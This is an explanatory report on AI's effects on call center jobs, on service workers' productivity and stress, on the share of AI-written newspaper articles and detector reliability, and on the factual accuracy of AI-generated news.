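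Revelio Labs also compared call centers with other office work in middle-income countries. The two followed similar trends before ChatGPT, but afterwards call centers stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. This makes a general economic slowdown a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out ordinary websites and apps that let customers solve problems themselves, or a reversal of pandemic hiring specific to call centers. Revelio Labs relies heavily on online career profiles, which may cover call center workers poorly in some countries.

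Contact center jobs have continued to grow in the Philippines, the largest center for outsourced phone service. Contact centers there employed 1.68 million people in 2025, about 4 percent more than in 2024, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The figures come from the industry's association, which forecasts 1.73 million for 2026. The association has an interest in sounding confident, but its figures and those showing losses in richer countries could both be right, since the Philippines may be gaining the work those countries are losing.

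Slok thinks AI is helping the industry grow. He argues that companies buy more of a service when it gets cheaper, just as coal use rose after steam engines became more efficient. The Philippine data fit this idea but don't prove it. Contact center revenue rose by about 7 percent in 2025 and employment by 4 percent, so revenue per worker rose by about 3 percent. AI could have caused that increase by making workers more productive, but higher prices would have had the same effect.

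His other evidence is weaker. He points out that between 2021 and July 2026, unemployment fell from about 9 to 5 percent in the Philippines and from about 7 to 6 percent in India. But in 2021 both countries were still recovering from the pandemic. The whole Philippine outsourcing industry, including back-office and IT work, employs about 1.9 million people in a workforce of roughly 50 million. Even if it lost a tenth of its jobs, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. India's unemployment rate is an even weaker indicator of call center jobs.

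The Philippine outsourcing industry's 2022 plan called for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, but its new forecast is 1.85 to 2.14 million, according to Sellers. The low end is slightly below the industry's 2025 workforce of 1.89 million, so the industry now allows that it may stop growing. Jack Madrid, who heads the industry association, blamed AI, changes in what clients buy and competition from other countries.

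The old target was ambitious even without AI. The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that reaching it from 2025 would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year, while actual growth in 2025 was 3.7 percent. He also warns that US proposals to discourage offshore call centers could lead clients to postpone expansion before any rule takes effect. If Philippine hiring slows in 2027, AI won't be the only possible cause.

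How many offshore jobs AI replaces depends heavily on its price. Gartner forecasts that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore workers cost, according to Sellers. That price would protect jobs in Manila, but it is about three times what Intercom now charges per resolution. If AI gets cheaper instead, as it might given Tannenbaum's figure of $0.06 per conversation, low wages will protect offshore workers much less.

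### What call center workers do next

According to Revelio Labs, only 10.8 percent of call center workers who changed jobs in middle-income countries moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), software or data work. Median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent for these moves. Half of all the job changers went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures include people who chose to leave, and people who lost their jobs may well have done worse.

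In Denmark, workers who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation by the end of 2024, often to IT support or clerical work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But these workers used AI and moved to new jobs in a rich country with a flexible labor market, so we can't infer from their success what happens to someone in Manila whose employer closes a call center.

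Many workers whose tasks AI takes over stay with their employer. Gibson reports that in Gartner's newer survey, 71 percent of leaders were moving service workers into different roles within customer service, and 39 percent were moving some to other parts of the business. Those percentages are shares of organizations, so the number of workers moved could be a few or thousands.

None of these figures include young people who were never hired, because they had no call center job to leave. In lower-income countries, entry-level office work has given women and young people a way into stable employment, according to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio Labs. If call centers stop recruiting, those people will need another way in, even if every current worker keeps a job.

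## How does AI change the work of the service staff who remain?

Service workers answer customers faster with an AI assistant, and new workers gain the most. The best workers gain little, and two studies found that the quality of their service fell. An assistant also seems to make the job somewhat easier. Union surveys report more complaints, closer monitoring and more stress, but they mostly concern other kinds of AI. Unlike an assistant, which helps workers with the customers they get, a chatbot changes which customers reach them, and call-scoring software is a tool for managers.

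### The largest gains go to new workers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied support workers at a large American company that sells business software. (Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the US payroll study described above, with a different team.) The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small businesses. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies and relevant help pages. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom got the assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021.

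Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The average chat became nearly four minutes shorter, down from 43 minutes, and workers handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction didn't change overall. The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and had slightly lower customer satisfaction scores. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

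Managers chose who got the assistant first, so this wasn't a randomized experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker's change after getting the assistant with that of workers who didn't have it at the time. The company had run a small randomized pilot, but the researchers couldn't identify its control group, so they compared the 22 pilot workers who had the assistant with other workers. They found effects of a similar size.

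Zhang and Narayandas ran a year-long randomized experiment with 138 workers and more than 250,000 chats. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers with AI suggestions replied 22 percent faster on average, and a brand-new worker would reply about 70 percent faster. The suggestions improved the mood of customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, but did little for customers with repeat complaints, such as recurring delivery problems, because a kinder message doesn't fix the deliveries.

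Fast replies from workers could even backfire after a chatbot had failed, because customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. In those chats, slower replies improved customers' mood. A company that makes everyone start with a chatbot may therefore lose some of the benefit of giving its workers an AI assistant.

### Having the assistant and using it

The largest experiment is Ni, Wang and colleagues' *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which tested an assistant on Taobao before Alibaba tried the autonomous chatbot there. It involved 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job, who dealt with refunds, exchanges and other problems after a purchase. From January 23 to February 19, 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had the assistant, which suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. They could send the suggested text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

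Workers mostly ignored the AI assistant, using its text in only about 22 percent of chats. Comparing workers who used it with those who didn't would be misleading. Workers with low ratings used it more, so the assistant would look harmful even if it had no effect. A fair comparison is between everyone who had the assistant, whether or not they used it, and everyone who didn't, which measures the effect of access.

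Random assignment also makes it possible to estimate the effect of use. If the assistant affects customers only when workers use its text, the whole difference between the two groups must come from the chats where they did. Access raised ratings by 0.042 points, and it raised use from zero to 22.8 percent of chats (on days with at least one rating). So

effect of use = effect of access / increase in use = 0.042 / 0.228 ≈ 0.18 points.

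The assumption seems reasonable, since Ni and colleagues found no clear change among workers who had the assistant but never used it.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Repeat contact within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The effect of giving workers access is more relevant to a company deciding whether to buy such a tool, because the company can't assume that workers will use every suggestion. Access shortened a chat of nearly eight minutes by about five seconds.

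Customers were a little happier when workers had access to the assistant, but their problems came back about as often. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a change in the repeat-contact rate of more than about half a percentage point in either direction. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new powers. A worker who couldn't approve a refund before still couldn't, but could explain the situation sooner and reply faster.

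### Why the weakest workers gained and the best lost

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Workers, by earlier rating | Rating before and during the experiment (workers with access) | Effect of access on rating | Effect of access on repeat contacts | Effect of use on time away from the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.81 | No clear change | −26% |
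| Second | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.19 | No clear change | −11% (could be chance) |
| Middle | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.08 | No clear change | −17% |
| Fourth | 3.64 → 3.67 | −0.02 (could be chance) | No clear change | −23% |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.28 | +0.9 points | +27% (weak evidence) |

They attribute the last row to the assistant disrupting the best workers' routines. Taobao workers usually have two or three chats open. When the best workers used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats ("time away"), mainly in the later stages of the chat, after the assistant had made its suggestions. They also took 17 percent longer to reply while carrying out the solution (weak evidence) and 19 percent longer while wrapping up. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, but later ones didn't clearly change. That would make sense if some customers gave up waiting and started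 again.

Ni and colleagues also checked several other explanations. The best workers dealt with a similar mix of problems to the weakest, and the assistant's diagnosis was right about as often for both groups. The best workers used its suggestions in 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the weakest, so they probably weren't relying on it too much. They also had no more chats open than the best workers without the assistant. It remains unclear why the assistant would lead only the best workers to spend more time in other chats.

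Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. The average worker had only about 37 rated chats before the experiment, so luck could easily move a worker's average by 0.3 points. Workers who landed in the lowest fifth after a run of harsh ratings would probably get better ratings the next month, with or without AI, and those who landed in the highest fifth after a lucky month would probably get lower ones.

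Comparing workers with and without the assistant within each fifth would remove this problem. But the regression that Ni and colleagues report adjusts for one trend shared by all workers, not for a separate trend in each fifth. Its estimates are close to the simple before-and-after changes in the table, and the paper doesn't give those changes for workers without the assistant. The estimated effect of using the assistant in the lowest fifth, 2.1 points, is also implausibly large, because it would lift the weakest workers from 2.2 to 4.3, above the best workers' 4.0.

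So the true differences between the fifths are probably smaller than those in the table, perhaps much smaller. The same problem could affect the figures on time away, because workers with good ratings in the first month may also have had an unusually quiet month. The problem doesn't affect the average results for all workers.

Evidence beyond this experiment also supports the finding that assistants help weaker workers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their data for regression to the mean and found no strong sign of it. The newest workers also gained the most in both their study and Zhang and Narayandas', and regression to the mean doesn't explain this pattern because the length of time someone has worked there doesn't depend on luck in last month's ratings.

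Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant they studied spread the habits of good workers. Its developers had trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. After the rollout, weaker workers' chats became worded more like those of stronger workers. Workers also seem to have learned from the assistant. During outages, those who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than before they got it, but only if they had tended to follow its suggestions. This evidence is less certain because outages were rare and didn't happen at random.

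The two explanations are compatible. Copying good habits mostly helps people who lack them, but that doesn't explain why the best workers would get worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the AI's suggestions may distract these workers or tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The evidence that AI spreads good habits is stronger than the evidence that it disrupts routines. Both studies used models that are now old, and better suggestions might help experts too.

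### Harder cases and angrier customers

A chatbot can make a service worker's job harder even if it works well. Suppose 60 of every 100 customers have a simple problem and 40 have a hard one, and a chatbot solves 40 of the simple ones. Workers are left with 20 simple problems and 40 hard ones. A worker who handles 30 customers a day then gets 20 hard cases instead of 12. If the chatbot also annoys the customers it fails to help, they will be angrier when they reach a person.

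Sean O'Brady, who studies call center work at McMaster University in Canada, says in Isaacs' *Angry callers, complex calls* (2026) that AI already handles the simple requests, which leaves workers with more complex calls and angrier callers. He also reports that many workers are on medication and that more are taking stress leave. The interview gives no figures, and call centers were stressful before AI.

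A South Korean union federation surveyed 168 call center workers in late 2025, according to Lee's *S. Korea* (2026). The workers reported an average of 10.1 complaints a day after AI arrived, up from 8.6 before. About 61 percent said their working conditions had got worse, and only 1.5 percent said management had consulted workers about the change. The survey was small and relied on workers' memories of how many complaints they used to get. Still, the federation also surveyed 706 people who had used AI at call centers, and 54 percent were dissatisfied, so it is plausible that workers hear their complaints.

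The Taobao chatbot experiment can't settle the question. The chatbot took less than 10 percent of chats, too few to change the mix of cases much. Wang and colleagues relied on work records and transcripts, which don't show how stressful it was to supervise several chats at once. The researchers warn that full-time supervisors could become emotionally exhausted and lose their skills.

By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when workers had an AI assistant, customers' messages became clearly more positive and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 percent of chats. These workers were still answering the same kinds of customers as before.

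### Mood, monitoring and pay

Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), asked workers at an American meal delivery company to rate their mood at the end of each day. The company gave its chat workers an AI assistant on randomly chosen dates. Those who worked only in chat became happier, especially the newer ones. Those who also answered phone calls or emails, where they had no assistant, became less happy on days when they did that work. The researchers think these workers had got used to the help.

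Workers with the assistant had fewer bad days, but also fewer days when they felt "very happy". In interviews, workers said they found it rewarding to solve customers' problems. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that workers may lose some of that feeling if the job turns into clicking on suggestions.

Alibaba anonymously surveyed 834 Taobao workers five months after its assistant experiment. About two thirds of both the highest- and the lowest-ranked workers agreed that the assistant's suggestions made their work easier. The survey couldn't include people who had already quit.

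At the software company, new workers with the assistant were also less likely to leave. Among workers with less than six months in the job, 25 percent of those without the assistant left, and the share was about 10 percentage points lower among those with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about this result because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

Workers are much less positive about AI that monitors them. The Communications Workers of America, a US union, surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call center members in 2023, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing*. Most said AI tools had sped up their work, increased monitoring and made the job more stressful. But in a statement for the union, Ameenah Salaam noted that not all AI tools had these effects. Most respondents said tools that give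 automated feedback on their performance increased their stress. The survey recorded members' opinions, which don't establish that the tools caused these effects, and it predates most of today's tools.

Monitoring also affects job security. A manager used to listen to a few calls, but an LLM can now go through transcripts of all of them. O'Brady says a company that wants to dismiss someone can use this to find every mistake they made, and that even top performers make some. Some union contracts limit this monitoring, and one bans keyword searches of calls. In cases his team studied in Germany and Italy, companies could monitor teams but not individuals.

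There is less evidence on pay than on other changes to the work. At the software company, bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay, and managers thought the assistant may have raised bonuses. They said companies usually raise the targets when too many workers reach them, so the gain might not last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay data to check this. During the Taobao chatbot experiment, Alibaba paid workers for the chats they supervised even if the chatbot finished them alone, but it could lower that rate later.

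Many of the remaining jobs are also getting broader. In Gartner's survey of 321 service leaders in autumn 2025, 85 percent were expanding workers' responsibilities as AI reduced the number of customer contacts. For workers, that could mean a more interesting job with better pay, or just more work.

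## How much published news is written by AI?

About 9 percent of the articles that American newspapers put online in the summer of 2025 contained AI-written text, and few carried a disclosure. Both findings come from an audit that Russell and colleagues released in October 2025, which is still the best measurement. The overall share holds up well under testing, but a verdict on a single article is less certain and often doesn't show what the AI did. The share has probably risen since, but nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026.

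### What the audit counted

Russell and colleagues started with 6,175 American newspaper websites and kept 1,528, mostly those with a working RSS feed (a list of new articles that software can read). About twice a week from June 15 to September 15, 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper, collecting 186,507 in all. The detector Pangram labeled 17,059 of these articles as either AI-generated (5.2 percent) or mixed (3.9 percent).

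| Articles | Share flagged (AI-generated or mixed) |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime and law | 5.2% |
| War and conflict | 4.3% |

(The paper calls the weather figure an average AI likelihood, which should be close to the share flagged.)

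Weather reports suit automation, but they made up less than 1 percent of the sample, so they account for only about 0.2 of the 9.1 points.

The gap between large and small papers comes from a minority of the small ones. Half of the small papers had less than 3 percent of their articles flagged, while in a few the share was far higher, up to 100 percent. The typical large paper had just under 2 percent flagged, which is close to the figure for the typical small paper. Only 24 papers counted as large, and the circulation figures, mostly from 2019, cover about half of the sample. Large papers have more readers per article, so AI text probably makes up less than 9 percent of the newspaper articles Americans read.

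AI use varies widely by owner. According to FE News, an earlier version of the paper put the rate at 20.9 percent for Boone Newsmedia and 13.4 percent for Advance Publications, two owners of local papers. Hearst and Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post, were both below 1 percent. Pangram flagged 81 percent of Advance's weather articles. Boone used AI across more topics, and Pangram flagged 68 percent of its science and technology articles and 56 percent of those on lifestyle and leisure.

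Most of the flagged articles in other languages were in Spanish. Some may be English articles that people wrote and software translated, which could set off the detector, but translation alone probably can't explain a rate of 31 percent. When Russell and colleagues had an LLM translate 100 articles that Pangram had labeled human-written, Pangram flagged only 4 of the Spanish versions. Other translation tools might give different results.

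### Opinion pages

Russell and colleagues also checked 44,803 opinion articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. From June to September 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces but only 0.7 percent of news articles in the same papers. It labeled most of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed.

Guest writers account for most of the pieces flagged for AI use. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while fewer than 0.5 percent of pieces by veteran columnists were flagged. Editors may know how their own reporters work, but when a senator's office submits a piece, they see only the finished text.

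Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports that Pangram rated 10 of 310 guest pieces from the same three papers in a single month in summer 2026 as at least 80 percent AI. Another 40 were partly AI-generated, according to a summary in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). Together these make up 16 percent of the guest pieces, but that figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 4.6 percent, which also covered the papers' own columnists.

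### Testing the detector

The audit depends entirely on Pangram. At the 0.08 percent false positive rate that outside researchers found, about 150 of the audit's 17,059 flags would be false. False positives could explain the whole result only if the rate were more than a hundred times higher.

False positives matter more where AI text is rare. Pangram flagged 0.7 percent of news articles in the three national papers, and about one in nine of those flags could be false. The 25-fold rise the paper reports in AI use in opinion pieces since 2022 means little, because the true starting point may have been zero. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody was using an LLM to write them, and false positives alone would produce about that many.

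A detector also misses some AI text. The two kinds of error combine as follows:

share flagged = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that a newer version, Pangram 4.1, caught about 97 percent of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. With a detection rate of 97 percent and the outside false positive rate,

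true share = (9.1% − 0.08%) / (97% − 0.08%) ≈ 9.3%.

If the older version of Pangram used in the audit caught only 80 percent of AI text, the true share would be about 11 percent. So Pangram's errors probably make the audit's figure slightly too low. The figure also leaves out light AI editing, which Pangram doesn't count as AI text.

The audit's comparison with a second detector, GPTZero, was less reassuring. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 500 it had labeled human-written. GPTZero agreed with about 98 percent of the human-written labels but only 78 percent of the AI-generated ones. The researchers suggest that the two detectors treat mixed text differently. That doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because they counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI, and GPTZero labeled the other 108 articles in the AI-generated group human-written.

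If GPTZero had checked the whole sample and disagreed with Pangram at the same rates, it would have flagged roughly 6 to 10 percent of all articles, depending on how it classified the ones Pangram labeled mixed. The two detectors would therefore produce similar estimates for the industry but often disagree about a particular article, so one flag isn't enough evidence for an editor to accuse a reporter.

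Desai and colleagues found better agreement in late 2026. Several general-purpose AI models, prompted simply to judge whether a human or AI wrote each text, agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93 to 98 percent of 1,000 recent news articles. Pangram classified most of the articles as human-written, which makes agreement easier to reach.

Pangram also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it benefits if publishers worry about AI text. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* lists four of the audit's authors as working for Pangram, including its co-founder Max Spero.

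Another check supports the detector. Russell and colleagues collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025. Pangram flagged almost nothing these reporters wrote before ChatGPT came out, but about 16 percent of their articles from 2023, 36 percent from 2024 and 40 percent from 2025. If their style set off the detector, it should have flagged their older work too. The researchers chose these reporters because Pangram had flagged their work, so the percentages don't apply to reporters in general.

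### What "mixed" leaves open

Pangram labels an article mixed when some passages look human-written and others look AI-written. Of the flagged articles, 43 percent were mixed. The reporter may have asked an LLM to rewrite one clumsy paragraph, or may have written an introduction and left the rest to the LLM.

The AI text may also come from outside the newsroom. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports Pangram's own count of releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor. In June 2026, 48 percent of them contained AI text, about twice the share a year earlier. A reporter who pastes paragraphs from such a release can produce a mixed article without using a chatbot. Quotations can also bring AI text into an article. Among articles with quotations long enough to test, Pangram found an AI-written quotation in 24 percent of the flagged articles and 3 percent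 of those it labeled human-written.

Some papers may also be using AI to reword stories that others have already published. Pangram labeled 3 percent of copies AI-generated when several papers had published exactly the same article, and 14 percent when the copies were similar but not identical.

Pangram's labels for individual passages may also be unreliable. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes trials in which Pangram gave identical sentences different labels when the surrounding text changed. Pangram also rated a 2024 journal article as 93 percent human, although the article openly credited many passages to ChatGPT. These few trials by a critic don't give an error rate, but they are a good reason not to rely on Pangram's highlighting to show which parts of a mixed article AI wrote.

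### Newer figures and other countries

The audit's team has since added articles up to June 12, 2026 and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, according to the project website's change log, AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025). The log doesn't give a new overall share.

To compare AI detectors, Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 articles that American outlets published on November 10 and 11, 2026. Pangram labeled 188 of them as AI, about double the audit's rate. The researchers didn't choose the articles to represent American news, so this is only weak evidence of a rise.

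A separate study, summarized in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), gives some support to the pattern across outlets. The study ran several detectors on more than 40,000 news articles and also found a large rise, with local and college outlets adopting AI fastest.

Measurements outside the United States are rare. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) used a purpose-built detector on samples from three Turkish news outlets and estimated that ChatGPT had rewritten or revised about 2.5 percent of their articles since 2023. The share was about the same in January 2026 as in 2023. Turkish newsrooms probably use AI more now than they did then, so some of the 2.5 percent may be false positives. A false positive rate of just 1 percent would account for a large part of the result.

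Figures for the whole web are higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They correct for detector errors much as the formula above does, but use separate error rates for different languages and kinds of page. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that about half of new English-language articles online are mainly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite counted articles and lists of every kind, so its figure isn't an estimate for newspapers.

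### Quartz and Cleveland.com

Quartz, a business news site, publishes nearly all of its daily website reporting under one byline. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under that byline on October 8, 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. In an eight-hour day, that would be about one article every nine minutes. Waugh estimates the output at around 20,000 words a day, most of it rewritten from other sources.

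The evidence that AI wrote these articles is indirect but strong. Nobody could report and write that much alone, and a detector rated one feature as entirely AI-written. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025 and seems more interested in its newsletters, which appear to contain original journalism. As Quartz's website shows, one person with an LLM can add as many articles in a day as a small newsroom, so a count of articles can easily change even if no other journalist works differently.

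Cleveland.com and its newspaper, the Plain Dealer, use AI more openly. They belong to Advance, one of the heavier users in the audit. In October 2025 their editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist", and filled the job in January. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a plan in which reporters gather the information and the specialist uses a chatbot to turn it into an article, then checks the facts. Quinn hoped reporters would spend more time gathering news and less time typing.

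These articles carry the reporter's name next to "Advance Local Express Desk". According to Oremus and Nover (2026), a note at the end says that the article "was produced with assistance from AI tools" and that staff reviewed it. This is much more than most newspapers disclose, but the AI writes the whole draft, and readers could easily take "assistance" to mean that it only corrected the spelling.

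The site also uses AI to find stories, fix grammar and turn its daily podcast into articles, according to WYSU (2026). Quinn defended the rewrite desk in a February 2026 column and drew criticism from across the industry. Poynter reported that the site faced more criticism about two months later for AI-generated videos on social media, one of them presented by a talking cartoon building.

### What newsrooms allow and what they tell readers

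Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for a note telling readers that AI had been used. Only 7 articles had one. An earlier check, which still appears in the abstract of their conference version, found notes in 5 of 100. None of the ten reporters whose older work they examined disclosed any AI use.

The check took one article from each paper, so it is a better measure of how many papers disclose AI use than of how many articles do. Advance, for example, labels its automated weather reports and publishes many of them, so the share of all flagged articles with a note could be higher than 3.5 percent. Some mixed articles may not need a note, if the AI only polished a sentence or the AI text came from a press release.

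Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and 2 banned it. All 200 had at least one flagged article, so newspapers that keep AI out are probably underrepresented. But *How News Organizations Inform Their Readers of the Use of AI*, which examined 100 leading print organizations and 50 online outlets in the US, also found very few published rules.

The two papers with bans are the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, a student newspaper. Under the Daily's policy, editors can fire anyone who uses generative AI to produce content. The Decoder's *Nearly one in ten US newspaper articles are partly AI-written* reports that Pangram still flagged articles in both papers as AI-generated. Some of these could be false positives, but a ban is hard to enforce when an editor sees only the finished article.

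AP pioneered automated earnings stories, but in 2024 it did not allow most of its staff to use generative AI for publishable text, according to Fortune (2024). It still published automated earnings and sports stories and tested AI translation into Spanish. Each of these stories carried a note explaining the technology's role.

Russell and colleagues quote a sample policy from newspapers that allow AI. It requires journalists to check AI-generated text for accuracy and tell readers about its use and limitations. PennLive, another Advance site, is among the outlets that allow AI.

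The Wall Street Journal's opinion section takes a looser approach. In August 2026 it acknowledged that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI for an op-ed, and its opinion editor called AI "a fact of modern life". *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the paper cares more about whether a piece reflects the author's genuine opinion. That position is fairly consistent, since famous people have long had ghostwriters for their op-eds. It makes less sense for news, where readers need to know that someone has checked the facts. Russell and colleagues' check of flagged articles suggests that the facts often go unchecked (see *How accurate is AI-written news?*).

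## How accurate is AI-written news?

In American newspapers, AI-written articles contain false claims far more often than human-written ones. In the best direct comparison, from the summer of 2025, 41 of 100 AI-generated articles had at least one false claim, compared with 5 of 100 human-written ones. Some of that gap may come from the kind of newspaper that uses AI. Template-based news seems to have a better record, and its errors usually come from bad data. In the best-known newsroom failures of recent years, a false claim or quotation reached readers because nobody had checked the AI's text against its source.

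### Checking 200 articles by hand

As part of the newspaper audit described in the previous section, Russell and colleagues looked for factual errors in 100 articles that the detector Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human-written. With samples of this size, the true share with errors could be anywhere from about 32 to 51 percent for the AI-generated articles and from 2 to 11 percent for the human-written ones, so chance can't explain the gap.

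The errors include a wrong date in the Santa Fe Reporter, which said a government program would expire in 2030. The correct year was 2027. The Suncoast News quoted members of a county board, but most of the quotations don't appear in the transcript of the meeting. Many were close paraphrases of what people had said. The Advocate-Messenger, in an article about its own history, reported that it prints five days a week, but it prints only twice a week.

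Russell and colleagues call all such errors hallucinations, but AI may not have caused every one. An LA Sentinel article said 52 percent of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance program, when the correct figure was 19 percent. The sentence began "We know that" and reads like something a speaker said at an event. If so, a reporter working without AI could have printed the same mistake. The same article called Donald Trump the "former President" in 2025, which looks more like an LLM relying on old training text.

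The researchers "manually reviewed" the articles, but the paper doesn't report how many people checked each one or whether they knew if it was labeled as AI-written. Someone who knows that an AI wrote an article may look harder for mistakes. But this would explain the whole gap only if the checkers missed about seven of every eight human-written articles with a false claim, which is hard to believe.

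A bigger problem is that the two groups of articles came from different places. A newspaper with two employees may be more likely to use AI and also more likely to print errors with or without it. The topics differ too, and a health article contains more facts to get wrong than a report on a school concert. A fairer test would compare articles from the same newspaper on the same subject. Russell and colleagues have already collected thousands of articles by ten reporters, written before and after the reporters apparently began using AI. Checking a sample from each period would show whether these reporters now make more mistakes.

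### Why most articles with errors may still be human-written

Human-written articles are so much more common that they probably account for most of the articles with false claims. Applying the two error rates to the whole audit gives a rough count:

| Pangram's label | Articles in the audit | Share with a false claim | Articles with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 169,400 | 5% | 8,500 |
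| Mixed | 7,300 | Not checked | 400 to 3,000 |
| AI-generated | 9,800 | 41% | 4,000 |

The range for mixed articles assumes that their error rate lies between the rates for AI-written and human-written articles. Even at the top of that range, more than half of the articles with false claims were human-written.

This result depends heavily on the 5 percent rate for human-written articles, which is based on just five articles. If the true rate were below about 2.4 percent, which the sample can't quite rule out, the AI-generated articles would account for more errors than the human-written ones, despite being so few.

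The balance also changes quickly as AI use grows. Leaving the mixed articles aside, the two groups contribute equally when

0.41 × AI share = 0.05 × (1 − AI share),

which gives an AI share of about 11 percent. It was 5.2 percent in the summer of 2025 and has probably risen since. Newer models may make fewer errors, which would push that point further away.

An AI-generated article in the audit was about eight times as likely as a human-written one to contain a false claim, and this rate matters more to a reader than the total number of articles with false claims. If the AI-generated articles had been as accurate as the human-written ones, the audit would have included about 3,500 fewer articles with false claims, a reduction of roughly a quarter.

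### Templates repeat the mistakes in their data

AP has said the error rate in its earnings stories fell after it automated them. This is plausible because software doesn't transpose digits when it copies a number.

Automated news software uses the figures it receives without checking them. In July 2015, an automated AP story reported that Netflix shares had lost 71 percent of their value since the start of the year. Netflix had just split each share into seven. A shareholder who had owned one share now had seven, each worth 29 percent of the old price, so the holding had roughly doubled in value (7 × 0.29 ≈ 2.0). The template had no rule for share splits, and AP had to correct the story.

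The Los Angeles Times had a similar problem with Quakebot, a program that writes short articles from US Geological Survey alerts. On June 21, 2017, Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara, California, strong enough to cause serious damage, but nobody there had felt anything. The earthquake had happened in 1925, and the survey's software sent out a new alert when a researcher corrected the earthquake's location in the survey's records. The newspaper soon deleted its automated tweet and explained the mistake.

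Quakebot had accurately copied an alert that was itself wrong. The alert was dated 2025, eight years in the future, so a simple rule rejecting future dates would have stopped the article. Programmers can add such a rule once and prevent the error in every later article, but an editor who corrects an invented quotation in one LLM draft does not prevent another in the next.

But the same property makes a bad rule more harmful, because if a template misreads one column in a data feed, every story that uses the column will be wrong until somebody notices.

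### How errors got past newsrooms

Five well-known cases show where the checking of LLM-era news broke down.

| Case | Check that failed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| CNET, 2023 | Editors revised the AI's drafts but missed factual errors | Up to two or three months |
| Chicago Sun-Times, 2025 | No editor at the newspaper reviewed the section | Two days |
| Ars Technica, 2026 | Nobody compared the quotations with the source's own words | Quick retraction |
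| New York Times, 2026 | The reporter didn't check a quotation that an AI tool had supplied | Less than six weeks |
| Berlingske, 2026 | Nobody confirmed that the experts existed or had been interviewed | Unknown |

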